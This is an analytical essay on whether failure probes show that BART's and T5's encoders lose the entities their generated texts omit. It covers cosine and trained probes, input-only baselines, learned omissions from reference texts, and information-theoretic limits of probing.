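Their first probe has no parameters to train. It relies on the idea that if the encoder represents an entity weakly, removing the entity from the input should make little difference to the encoder output. Faille and colleagues took each graph with at least one omitted and one mentioned entity and replaced an entity with the unknown token, a placeholder for text outside the model's vocabulary. They ran the altered graph through the encoder, averaged the vectors, and measured the cosine of the angle between this average and the original one:

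$$\mathrm{sim}(g,g')=\cos\left(\bar g,\bar g'\right),\qquad \mathrm{sim}(g,g^{\setminus M})=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{sim}(g,g^{\setminus m_k})$$

Here $g$ is the encoder output for the full graph, and $g^{\setminus m_k}$ is the output after replacing the $k$-th of its $K$ mentioned entities. The same average over the omitted entities gives $\mathrm{sim}(g,g^{\setminus O})$. The result is the proportion of graphs for which

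$$\mathrm{sim}(g,g^{\setminus O})>\mathrm{sim}(g,g^{\setminus M})$$

For the Atasoy graph, this means replacing Turkey and measuring how far the average vector moves, then doing the same with Istanbul, Reşadiye and 2691.0, which the text gives correctly. The graph supports the hypothesis if the vector moves less for Turkey than the average for the other three. If omitted and mentioned entities didn't differ, the proportion of graphs supporting the hypothesis would be about 0.50.

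| Graphs | Omissions, hand labels | Distortions, hand labels | Automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| WebNLG training set | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| WebNLG development set | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| WebNLG test set, seen categories | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| WebNLG test set, unseen categories | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| KELM | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The omitted entity mattered less in 68% of the hand-labelled graphs, a clear tendency with many exceptions. On test graphs from categories absent from fine-tuning, the proportion was 52%, close to chance. Faille and colleagues suggest that BART encodes unfamiliar graphs less distinctively. But the KELM graphs were also unfamiliar and gave the highest proportion for omissions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

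The overall proportion for distortions was 0.44, so replacing a distorted entity usually changed the encoder output more than replacing a correct one. Faille and colleagues take this as a sign that distortions are not just a mild kind of omission.

The results could also reflect how often each entity occurs in the graph. Atasoy appears in four of her graph's five triples, and Turkey in only one. If the researchers replaced every occurrence of a name, replacing Atasoy would probably move the average much further, regardless of how well the encoder represented either entity. An entity that occurs in most of the triples is presumably hard to leave out of a text altogether, while a main subject with a rare name is an obvious candidate for misspelling. Frequency alone could therefore push the proportion above 0.50 for omissions and below it for distortions. Comparing only entities that occur equally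 often in the graph would test this explanation.

Name length could have a similar effect. The two-stage averaging that Faille and colleagues describe in their article should prevent this. But in her thesis, Faille reports exactly the same results and describes a single average over all tokens, which would give long names more weight. It isn't clear which method produced the results.

A small change in the average can also come from redundancy. If BART has learned that Istanbul is in Turkey, its encoder output may hardly change when the unknown token replaces "Turkey", because the rest of the graph still implies the country. The probe would then measure a weak signal for Turkey, even though the original graph indicated the country both directly and through Istanbul.

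### The trained probe

The second probe is a standard failure probe, which predicts from the averaged encoder output whether the text will omit (or distort) a given entity. Faille and colleagues tried a single-layer version and one with a hidden layer. The last column of the table gives the F1 of a logistic regression trained only on simple features of the input, not on the encoder output.

| Error to predict (hand labels) | Single layer, F1 | Single layer, balanced accuracy | Two layers, F1 | Two layers, balanced accuracy | Input features only, F1 |
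|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Distortions | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Either | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The balanced accuracies for distortions are uncertain because the article gives conflicting figures. Elsewhere it reports 0.79 instead of 0.88 for the single-layer probe and 0.84 instead of 0.79 for the two-layer probe. Its figures for omissions are consistent.

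Both versions predict omissions well above chance, and the hidden layer improves the predictions. On the unseen WebNLG categories, where the parameter-free probe detected almost nothing, the two-layer probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 for omissions, the same as on the full test set. So the averaged vectors contain information related to omission even on unfamiliar graphs, though cosine similarity doesn't detect it.

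A probe trained on omissions had a balanced accuracy of 0.48 on distortions, and a probe trained on distortions had 0.51 on omissions, both close to chance. Faille and colleagues conclude that the encoder represents omitted and distorted entities in qualitatively different ways. This is a problem for the simplest version of their hypothesis, in which the encoder represents some entities weakly and the decoder then distorts or omits them. If the same weakness caused both errors, a probe trained on one should have had some success with the other.

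### Checks on the trained probe

When Faille and colleagues shuffled the training labels, the F1 fell to 0.00 and the balanced accuracy to 0.50 for every set of labels. The retrained probe therefore never correctly identified an error, and it probably answered "mentioned" every time. This suggests that the evaluation is sound, but shuffling can't rule out that the original probe learned which entities BART tends to omit.

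The random-encoder check is better evidence on that point. With random weights in BART's encoder, the two-layer omission probe had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.49 and a mean F1 of 0.31 over five random seeds. Random encoders usually preserve a good deal of word identity, so if the original probe had mainly been recognising entities, it should still have beaten chance here, and it didn't. However, BART is surely more likely to omit some entities than others, so even a crude entity detector ought to beat chance slightly. Faille and colleagues don't mention retuning the probe for the random vectors, and its F1 varied a lot between seeds (a standard deviation of 0.13), so part of the drop may come from a probe that trained badly.

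Faille and colleagues also tested the probe on entities that BART mentions in some texts and omits in others, which make up 13% of the entities in the hand-labelled data. A probe that had only learned that BART usually omits Turkey would fail on the texts that mention it. On these entities the F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81, which they present as good performance on difficult examples, but the balanced accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.74.

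A different base rate explains the contradiction. Suppose that the probe is equally accurate on omitted and mentioned entities, with accuracy $a$, and that a share $\pi$ of the cases are omissions. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi a}{2\pi a+1-a}$$

With $a=0.77$, an F1 of 0.69 requires about a third of the cases to be omissions. With $a=0.74$, an F1 of 0.81 requires about three quarters. Dropping the assumption of equal accuracy changes the exact shares, but an F1 of 0.81 with a balanced accuracy of 0.74 is only possible if more than half of the cases are omissions. In the data as a whole, most entities are mentioned. If three quarters of the difficult cases were omissions, a classifier that labelled every case as omitted would get an F1 of 0.86, higher than the probe's.

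The probe did slightly worse on the difficult entities. Its balanced accuracy of 0.74 is still respectable and suggests that it detects more than the entity's name. It doesn't quite prove this, because the entities with mixed outcomes include those that BART omits nine times out of ten, and always predicting "omitted" for such an entity would usually be right. Shuffling the true labels within each entity would remove that advantage.

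The logistic regression tests whether simple features of the input can predict omissions. It used twelve features, including the number of triples, the entity's type and length, its position and number of occurrences in the graph, whether it was a subject or an object, and how often it appeared in the WebNLG training set. For omissions and distortions together, the features alone gave an F1 of 0.76, close to the probe's 0.82. Much of that probe's success may therefore come from properties of the input that can be detected without the encoder. For omissions alone, the regression's F1 was only 0.37.

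Faille and colleagues infer from the low score that only complex, non-linear features could identify omissions. That conclusion is too strong, since their single-layer probe reached 0.60. A regression can also get a low F1 on a minority class because it rarely predicts that class, and they report no balanced accuracy that would show whether this happened. The twelve features also leave out some obvious candidates, such as the property that links two entities and whether one entity makes another redundant. For example, the Atasoy graph gives two residences, Turkey and Istanbul, and a human writer might well drop Turkey because Istanbul implies it.

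A last problem is that reordered versions of the same graph may appear in both the training and test sets. Faille and colleagues describe a split of texts but don't state whether they kept all versions of a graph in the same set, and Faille doesn't state it in the thesis either. The paper reports that the development and test sets contain omitted and distorted entities absent from the training set, but the sets could still overlap a lot. If the texts were split at random, and a graph contributed four texts, a test text would have at least one other text from its graph in the training set about 97% of the time ($1-0.3^3$). Averaging removes most of the effect of triple order, so these texts' vectors would be very similar, and their labels would probably often agree.

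It's hard to tell how much this matters. If the trained probe relied on repeated graphs, it should also have had some success with the random encoder, where the siblings' averages would again be similar, but it had none. The parameter-free probe can't benefit from leakage because it learns nothing. But its significance tests count every text as a separate observation, so they overstate the amount of independent evidence if many of the texts come from the same graphs.

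### The same probes on T5

To see whether the results were specific to BART, Faille and colleagues repeated both probes with T5-small, which has 60 million parameters and six layers each in its encoder and decoder. T5 produced 72,498 distinct texts, none of them labelled by hand, and the algorithm found an omission in 39% of them.

| Automatic labels only | T5-small | BART-large |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe, F1 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
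| Trained probe, balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Parameter-free probe | 0.89 | 0.66 |

Faille and colleagues compare T5's trained probe with BART's results on hand labels, but BART's results on automatic labels are the like-for-like comparison, and on those the two models are very close. The parameter-free probe worked much better on T5, with a proportion of 0.81 on the unseen categories, against 0.44 for BART. Faille and colleagues suggest that this probe's usefulness depends on the encoder, and leave the reason to future work.

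BART's automatic results on entities with mixed labels make the agreement between the trained probes less reassuring than it looks. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.63 on these entities, whereas with hand labels it hardly changed. F1 fell less, from 0.79 to 0.70, and Faille and colleagues describe the results as slightly lower. A probe trained on automatic labels apparently gets much of its score from identifying the entity. One likely reason is that the algorithm keeps failing on the same names, as it did with RALI's nine. A probe can learn those names and score well by predicting omissions that exist only in the labels.

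T5's probe may have the same weakness, and Faille and colleagues report no score for it on entities with mixed labels. The automatic labels are still of some use, since BART probes trained on them made predictions that correlated at 0.70 with those of probes trained on hand-labelled omissions. The labels support the claim that something in T5's encoder output is related to omission, but they don't show that the effect is as strong as in BART.

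### Whether the encoder lost the entity

There is good evidence that BART's encoder output differs between omitted and mentioned entities. There is much less evidence for Faille and colleagues' conclusion that omitted entities have a weaker signal because the encoder has lost information. The trained probe can succeed with any kind of difference, including a strong and clear one. Only the parameter-free probe tests signal strength, and its result for distortions is evidence against their conclusion.

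A test for loss would check whether the encoder output still shows that Turkey is in the graph when the text omits it. Neither probe does this, though Faille and colleagues came very close. They used a content probe as an upper bound and trained it on 18,000 graphs and 198,000 entities, with entities picked at random from the rest of the data as negative examples. The two-layer version reached an F1 of 0.97 and a balanced accuracy of 0.98.

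Neither the article nor Faille's thesis gives a separate score for omitted entities. It also isn't clear whether the positive examples included any. Faille and colleagues describe these examples as entities "mentioned" in the graph, but elsewhere they use "mentioned" for entities that appear in the text.

The probe's overall score doesn't show whether the encoder loses the omitted entities, because they may be a small part of the test. Suppose that 1,000 entities are in their graphs, that the texts omit 100 of them, and that the content probe misses 30. Its overall recall is 97%. If all 30 misses are omitted entities, recall is 70% for those and 100% for the rest, which would be fairly direct evidence of a loss. If the misses are spread evenly, recall is 97% for both groups, and the probe can identify omitted entities such as Turkey from the encoder output as well as it can the others. The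 researchers already had the graphs, the labels and the probe, so the comparison would have taken little extra work.

The test would also need harder negative examples. A random entity from the rest of the data may be a food or an airport, and a probe could reject these for the Atasoy graph just by detecting that the graph is about a Turkish academic. Distinguishing Turkey from Norway or Greece would be a fairer test of whether the encoder output still identifies the country.

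Even a clear drop for omitted entities wouldn't establish that the drop caused the omissions, so Faille and colleagues' caveat about correlation would still apply. Besides interventions, they suggest probing the decoder's layers, which they had left out. In the abstract of a September 2023 lecture, Gardent treated the finding that omissions are already visible in the encoder's representations as equivalent to the claim that they "can be tracked back to the encoder", but the probes support only the finding about visibility.

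## Why a predictable failure need not begin in the encoder

Under greedy decoding, the encoder output has to contain some sign of every omission, whichever network is at fault. So a sign there that the text will omit Turkey doesn't show that the encoder caused the omission, even though the encoder runs first.

### What greedy decoding guarantees

With fixed weights, the encoder output $H$ determines the whole text, and the text determines whether an entity $e$ is missing from it. The omission label $o$ is therefore a function of $H$ and $e$:

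$$o=\phi(H,e)$$

This function exists for every trained model and is easy to build. We can copy the decoder, run the copy on $H$ until it reaches the end-of-text marker, and check the text for $e$. Used as a failure probe, this procedure would be right every time, however good or bad the model's encoder was.

Suppose a model describes every graph in full, and someone then changes only its decoder so that it omits Turkey whenever the graph also names a Turkish city. The encoder is as good as before, but a failure probe can now learn to predict the omissions, because the encoder output still contains information about which places are in the graph. The probe would even pass the test of shuffling labels within each entity.

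The argument applies one step earlier too. $H$ is itself a function of the input $x$, so

$$o=\psi(x,e)$$

and a strong enough classifier could predict every omission from the raw graph. Translation researchers already make predictions of this kind. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2022), in *PreQuEL*, built a system that predicts from a sentence alone how well a machine will translate it. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) ranked 6,028 source segments by features such as length and compared the rankings with the quality of the finished translations. Some sentences are harder than others, but nobody would conclude from a good prediction that the sentence made the mistake.

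Sampling weakens the argument only a little. $H$ then fixes the probability of an omission instead of the outcome, so the best possible probe would give that probability. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on decoder-only models' vectors, taken just before the first output token, to predict whether the model would solve a problem. On maths problems, the probes predicted the correctness of one model's greedy answers better than that of its majority vote over five sampled answers (AUROC 0.84 against 0.76), probably because greedy labels contain less noise. For another model, they predicted the majority vote's correctness better (0.85 against 0.68).

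### The margin over the input

Real probes are much weaker than a copy of the decoder. If a linear classifier on one averaged vector can predict omissions after training on a few thousand examples, then omission correlates with some fairly simple property of that average. Determinism doesn't guarantee such a correlation, so finding one is informative. How much we can learn about the encoder from it depends on how well a comparable classifier predicts omissions from the input alone.

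Nobody seems to have made this comparison thoroughly for omissions, but several studies of decoder-only models have made it for wrong answers. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) predicted whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer factual questions correctly. They trained one classifier on LLaMA's vectors and another on vectors from sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters that saw only the question. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) compared a probe with a classifier that used only prompt length. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried both length and TF-IDF, which counts the words in a question and gives more weight to unusual ones.

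| AUROC for predicting success or failure | Probe on the model's vectors | Input only |
|---|---|---|
| *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* | 0.88 | 0.66 (length) |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues, maths, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.64 (TF-IDF) |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues, code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 (TF-IDF) |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues, maths, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.73 (length) |
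| Seo and colleagues, ParaRel questions | 0.89 | 0.83 (sBERT) |
| Seo and colleagues, ParaRel, new domains at test | 0.70 | 0.58 (sBERT) |

The maths rows in the table are for greedy decoding. A probe that scores 0.90 can beat counting words by only 0.06, and for one model, question length predicted success better than the linear probe did. On ParaRel, LLaMA's accuracy varied so much between subject areas that a classifier could do well just by identifying the area. When Seo and colleagues trained and tested on different subject areas, both scores fell sharply, but the gap between them doubled.

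A probe's margin over a baseline is also less convincing when the baseline is weak. Prompt length is a very weak baseline for code, and a classifier with access to the words would surely have narrowed the gap. *Code Correctness* also regresses every dimension of the vectors on prompt length and probes the residuals. A researcher could do the same with an entity's frequency or position, but this method removes only the linear effects of measured properties.

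Seo and colleagues subtract the sBERT score from the probe's score and treat the remainder as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This assumes that sBERT captures everything relevant about the question. If sBERT misses how often a person appears in LLaMA's training data, the method counts the effect of that person's fame as self-awareness.

Even a fair margin doesn't show damage, because the vectors may contain information specific to this model, such as how familiar a name was in training, while the name is intact. Success on new datasets doesn't settle the matter either. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions and found that they also predicted correct answers on quite different knowledge datasets. They see this as a sign of something deeper than quirks of one dataset. They are probably right, but obscure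 names are hard in any dataset, so a probe that detected obscurity would transfer too.

### Four explanations for a successful failure probe

A probe's success, even by a good margin, is compatible with at least four explanations of why BART left out Turkey.

As the encoder's layers mixed information between positions, they may have erased whatever distinguished a graph with Turkey from one without it, or left it too weak to use. If so, a content probe should do worse on omitted entities than on the others, and a new decoder trained on the same encoder output could name Turkey only by guessing. No other explanation predicts the second result. Because guesses would sometimes be wrong, the model should also sometimes write the wrong country.

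The encoder may also have kept the country but marked it as unimportant. Training does not restrict the choice of content to the decoder, so the encoder could learn to make some of that choice. A content probe would then still detect Turkey, and changing only the mark should bring the country back into the text. If the encoder uses the same mark for every kind of entity, a failure probe trained on countries should also work on prizes and dates. Whether this counts as an encoder failure is partly a matter of definition, because the omission starts in the encoder but no information is lost there. Faille and colleagues' phrase "a weaker signal" could mean either a mark or a loss of information.

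A third possibility is that some property of the input, such as the rarity of a name, causes trouble in the decoder and is also visible in the encoder output. A decoder that has rarely produced "Reşadiye" may give its tokens a low probability, however clearly the encoder's vectors represent the name. A probe could still predict the omission if those vectors differ from the vectors of common names. If this explanation is right, the probe should do no better than chance among equally rare names. Erasing the trace of rarity from the encoder output should not change the omissions, but training the decoder on more rare names, with the encoder frozen, should reduce them. If the trace itself causes the omissions, erasing it would reduce them, and rarity would be hard to distinguish from a mark of unimportance.

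Finally, the model may have learned to omit. If the human writers of the training texts usually left out the country once they had named the city, BART was trained to do the same. This explains why the omission happens, but not where, so it can be true together with one of the other explanations. The encoder could have learned to mark the country for omission, or the decoder could have learned to skip it. Unlike the others, this explanation predicts that the model's omission rate for each property should follow the rate in the reference texts, and that training on complete texts should make the omissions go away.

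### A probe that detects only rarity

Suppose that 30% of the entities in a dataset are rare and that the texts omit those 60% of the time. They omit the rest 10% of the time. The encoder loses nothing, and a content probe would find every entity. A failure probe learns one rule, which is to predict "omitted" for rare entities and "verbalised" for the others. For 1,000 entities, this gives:

| | Probe predicts "omitted" (rare) | Probe predicts "verbalised" (common) |
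|---|---|---|
| Actually omitted (250) | 180 | 70 |
| Actually verbalised (750) | 120 | 630 |

$$F_1=\frac{2\times180}{2\times180+120+70}\approx0.65,\qquad \text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{180}{250}+\frac{630}{750}\right)=0.78$$

This is about as good as the two-layer probe for omissions in the study of BART, which had an F1 of 0.69 and a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The numbers in the example are invented, so the similarity is not evidence that BART's probe detects rarity. But the example does show that a probe can score this well even when the encoder loses no information.

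There is good evidence that a language model's internal vectors reflect how rare a word is. *FRAGE* (2018) examined the word vectors of a Transformer trained to translate between English and German and found rare and common words in different regions. A rare word's nearest neighbours were often other rare words unrelated in meaning. However, these are the encoder's input vectors, and a failure probe reads its output vectors. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) measured how unusual each token's vector was across the layers of three pretrained models. This measure correlated strongly with the token's frequency in the lower layers, but much less in the upper ones, which counts somewhat against the rarity explanation. A trained probe might still detect rarity there, because the measure captures only how far a vector lies from the bulk of the others.

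Some of the information a model carries about training frequency is specific to particular facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) predicted how often single terms, and pairs such as John Lennon and the Beatles, occur in the training data of OLMo-7B, a decoder-only model. The predictions used a measure of how well a linear map reproduces the model's step from a subject to its object. A regression fitted on one model could then be applied to another without counts from the second model's training data.

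Encoders don't necessarily represent rare words badly. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) trained a linear probe to identify words from BERT's vectors, and the probe did better on rarer words than on frequent ones. One likely reason is that frequent words have more senses, which spreads their vectors out. The study excluded words with fewer than 100 occurrences, so it provides no evidence about names that BERT had hardly ever seen. For the words it did include, the result is the opposite of what we would expect if encoders tended to lose rare content.

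### The reply from the omission study

Two results from Faille and colleagues count against a simple cause in the input. The regression on twelve data features had a low F1 (0.37), and the probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74 on entities with mixed outcomes.

The only frequency feature counts how often an entity occurs in the WebNLG training set. BART was pretrained on far more text, so a name absent from WebNLG may have appeared often in the pretraining data or never. This limitation matters most for the KELM graphs, which supplied 4,459 of the 9,096 omissions that the students marked. Many entities in these graphs presumably have a count of zero, whether famous or obscure. The feature for a graph's subject category, such as athlete or food, is also blank for these graphs.

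An imprecise measure of rarity can by itself produce a large gap between the scores of a regression and a probe. In the worked example, suppose the regression has only a proxy for rarity that correctly classifies 70% of the rare entities and 70% of the common ones. It correctly flags 147 omissions and wrongly flags 273 verbalised entities. Its F1 is 0.44 and its balanced accuracy is 0.61, while the probe, which detects rarity directly, still scores 0.65 and 0.78. The encoder loses no information in either case, so a poor score for the regression may mean only that the researchers measured the wrong kind of frequency.

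The regression also has no feature for how the tokeniser splits a name, although it includes the number of characters. *Improving Robustness in Real-World Neural Machine Translation Engines* (2019) suggests that translation systems misspell names mainly because their tokenisers break unfamiliar ones into single characters. Copying one unknown token should be easier than copying a long string of letters in the right order. If so, the difficulty arises when the decoder writes the name, even though the long split is also visible in the encoder output.

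Sometimes the tokeniser destroys content before the encoder runs. In *Rethinking Negative Instances for Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2024), a model wrote "bront" for "brontë" because the vocabulary had no entry for the word, and the paper traces other omissions and substitutions to special characters missing from T5's vocabulary. A probe would find the encoder output deficient here, but the encoder would not be at fault because it never received the missing character. BART's tokeniser works on bytes and can represent any character, so this problem could affect only Faille and colleagues' experiment with T5.

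The result on entities with mixed outcomes doesn't rule out rarity as an explanation, because the group contains both rare names that BART usually omits and common names that it occasionally omits. In the worked example, if every entity appears in four texts and the outcomes are independent, the rarity probe has a balanced accuracy of about 0.64 on the mixed entities. With twenty texts per entity, its balanced accuracy is 0.77. The 0.74 that Faille and colleagues report lies between these figures.

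Shuffling the labels within each entity would control for how rare a name is, but not for how rarely two names occur together. Turkey may occur with Nurhan Atasoy only a few times in BART's training data and with Istanbul many thousands of times, and the OLMo results suggest that a model's vectors can reflect this difference. Redundancy and the linking property, both missing from the twelve features, can also vary for the same entity.

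### Omissions learned from reference texts

Human writers probably leave things out because they are redundant too, and many of the texts used for training are incomplete. *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning to Correct Pathological Behaviors in Data-to-Text Generation* (2020) notes that reference texts don't always cover the whole input table, and that these mismatches lead models to omit or invent content. Summarisation is meant to leave things out. *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) points out that most words in a translation or a transcript have a counterpart in the source, whereas much of a dialogue should be left out of its summary. A probe for failures in summaries therefore has to distinguish wrong omissions from the many that are correct.

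The best-studied case is the E2E dataset, in which crowd workers described restaurants from lists of attributes such as food, price and area. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) explains that the organisers asked for every attribute but didn't penalise workers who skipped one. In a sample of 50 descriptions, roughly 40% omitted or added content. One description of a coffee shop called Cotto includes its price and low rating but leaves out its English food and riverside location.

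Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, tested whether models learn from such texts to omit attributes. They kept the texts and used a script to correct the inputs, deleting any attribute the writer had left out and adding any the writer had put in. They then retrained TGen, an encoder-decoder built from recurrent networks, which are an older design than the transformer. The table gives the share of attributes that TGen missed when run without the extra component that ranks its candidate texts.

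| Correction to the training data | Missed, original test set | Missed, corrected test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.77% | 9.81% |
| Added content only | 13.08% | 11.58% |
| Missing content only | 2.26% | 2.84% |
| Both | 0.56% | 1.31% |

Almost all of the improvement came from removing examples whose text left out an attribute listed in the input. Correcting the inputs also made them more varied, raising the number of distinct attribute lists in the training set from 4,862 to 8,362. Dušek and colleagues acknowledge that the harder examples may have helped, but they think the accuracy of the inputs mattered more, because the gain persisted when the test inputs were just as varied. Variety alone also seems unlikely to cut omissions by a factor of seven or more.

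TGen's ranking component, which picks one text from the beam search candidates, gives a clue about where these omissions arose. When Dušek and colleagues let it use the script to choose the most complete candidate, the share of missed attributes fell from 15.77% to 1.75%, with no change to the training data. All the candidates for a given input came from the same encoder output, so the encoder had evidently kept most of what the top candidate left out. Only 0.11% of TGen's attributes had wrong values, so it wasn't simply guessing the missing values. Nobody trained a failure probe on this encoder, but if the crowd workers skipped some attributes more than others, a probe could have predicted many of the omissions by detecting which attributes were in the input.

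Learned omission doesn't explain all the missed attributes, even on this dataset. Dušek and colleagues also retrained SC-LSTM, a model with a different mechanism for tracking attributes, and its share of missed attributes fell only from 18.90% to 17.39%. They suspect it couldn't handle the dataset for other reasons.

The references in WebNLG are much more complete. Faille and colleagues chose it partly so that errors would come from the model and not from noisy data. *Triples-to-Text Generation with Reinforcement Learning Based Graph-augmented Neural Networks* (2021) reports that human raters gave 50 references an average of 4.82 out of 5 for covering the input, and gave the three models it tested between 3.98 and 4.24. Those models evidently left out more than their training texts did. *Modeling Global and Local Node Contexts for Text Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2020) reports a smaller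 difference on the broader question of how clearly a text expresses the data, with 4.63 for the references and 4.54 for its best model.

On these figures, incomplete references are unlikely to explain most of BART's omissions, but they could still explain omissions of values that other triples imply. Raters may not mind when a writer leaves out a country that the city already implies, and an average rating would hide a habit limited to such cases. One could test this without access to either network by counting, for each property in the WebNLG training set, how often the writers left out its value when another triple implied it, and comparing the result with BART's omissions.

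## What it means for the encoder to contain information

A failure probe can succeed whether or not the encoder lost anything, so a content probe is the more direct test. Even if a content probe can't find Turkey in the encoder output, the output almost certainly still contains information about the country in the standard mathematical sense. The encoder may have lost the country in a more practical sense, but whether it did depends on the probe.

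### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

Let $X$ be the input graph, $H$ the encoder output and $D$ the text that the decoder writes. Let $Y$ be the answer to a yes-or-no question about the graph, such as whether it contains Turkey. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain $Y$ is before anyone looks at anything, and it is one bit if half of the graphs contain Turkey. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing another variable reduces that uncertainty:

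$$I(Y;H)=\mathrm{Ent}(Y)-\mathrm{Ent}(Y\mid H)$$

(Entropy is usually written $H$, but here $H$ is the encoder output.) If the encoder output always determines the answer, the mutual information is one bit. If it always leaves odds of nine to one, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. Mutual information is an average over a collection of graphs, so it is not defined for a single graph such as the Atasoy graph.

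Claude Shannon's theory of information includes a rule called the data-processing inequality. For an encoder-decoder, it gives

$$I(Y;X)\;\ge\;I(Y;H)\;\ge\;I(Y;D)$$

The encoder works only from the graph, and the decoder works only from $H$, so each can preserve or lose information about the graph but cannot add any. Sampling doesn't change this, because the random numbers are independent of the graph.

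If the texts name Turkey exactly when the graphs contain it, $D$ contains the full bit, and so must $H$. But $H$ can contain the full bit when $D$ doesn't, since the decoder can fail to write it down. A text can also keep some of the information without naming Turkey. For example, BART's text about Atasoy places her in Istanbul, and most readers can work out the country from that.

The rule also applies to probes. Averaging the rows of $H$ is another processing step, so any information a probe extracts from the average is also in $H$.

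### Whether an encoder loses anything in this sense

An encoder loses information in Shannon's sense only if it gives the same $H$ to different graphs. If every graph has its own $H$, the encoder is called injective, and someone could in principle recover each graph by looking up its $H$ in a table.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues concluded that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. They assumed that no two of these vectors are ever identical, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. This is a plausibility argument, and it ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

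*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for a different kind of model. The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. If all the model's components are smooth enough (real-analytic), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Some choice of weights gives the two prompts different vectors, which rules out the first case, so random initial weights separate the prompts with probability one. The paper also proves that any finite number of gradient-descent steps preserves the separation, because a step almost never maps a region of weights that has volume to one that has none.

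Their experiments agree with the theorem. Among 100,000 prompts, which make about five billion pairs, they found no two with the same final vector in any model they tested. Their algorithm SIPIT also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small's internal vectors without error.

The theorem does not cover encoders. Nikolaou and colleagues prove it for the vector at the last position of decoder-only models, where a causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. An encoder's self-attention has no such mask. SIPIT also depends on the mask, because it tries candidate tokens from left to right, which works only if later tokens can't affect the vector it is matching.

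The proof would probably carry over to the full encoder output. Attention without a mask is as smooth as attention with one, and weights that separate two inputs are easy to find. For example, if every layer adds nothing to its input, the encoder output is just the token and position vectors. Someone would still have to redo the part of the proof about training for an encoder-decoder. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for all of a transformer's vectors together, but only for random weights before training.

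The original T5 uses ReLU, an activation function with a kink at zero, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) treats ReLU models as slightly outside the formal scope of such proofs. Speech encoders are further outside, since their input isn't a sequence of tokens. The proofs also assume exact real numbers. In LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no identical vectors at full precision or after rounding the vectors to 8 bits, but a few after rounding to 4 bits. Vectors can also differ too little to be of much use. In the hardest cases, the vectors moved less per changed token as the prompts got longer.

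Even with these gaps, BART's $H$ very probably contains everything in the token sequence, including every entity that the generated text omits. But an encoder with random weights would contain everything too, and so does the graph itself. Mutual information therefore can't help locate the cause of an omission. *Before the Choice* (2026) suggests that studies of deterministic models should instead aim to find out how a model organises and uses the information it was given.

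### Strong probes and simple probes

Mutual information is also the basis of an argument about how powerful a probe should be. A probe $q$ gives a probability to each possible answer, and its loss is the average of $-\log_2 q(Y\mid H)$. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathrm{Loss}(q)=\mathrm{Ent}(Y)-I(Y;H)+\mathrm{KL}$$

The last term is the extra loss from the differences between the probe's probabilities and the true ones, and it is never negative. So $\mathrm{Ent}(Y)-\mathrm{Loss}(q)$ can't exceed the mutual information. If half of the graphs contain Turkey and a probe has a loss of 0.3 bits, $H$ contains at least 0.7 bits about Turkey. A stronger probe with a loss of 0.1 bits would raise this lower bound to 0.9 bits.

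Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex. Hewitt and Liang had worried that a strong probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the vectors encode. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between the two, because a probe can learn to predict $Y$ from $H$ only if $H$ contains information about $Y$.

They tested deep probes on a multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 versions for each estimate. BERT's vectors gave more information about parts of speech than context-free word vectors in only five of the languages. The gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61 in English and −0.06 bits in Basque. Under their assumptions, the true gain can't be negative, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. The researchers attribute the negative estimate to limited training data. So even their strongest probes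 were partly measuring how hard the information was to extract.

The argument for strong probes implies that a perfect probe would find the same amount of information in BERT's vectors as in the sentence, and would therefore reveal something about the language but nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this awkward conclusion and recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

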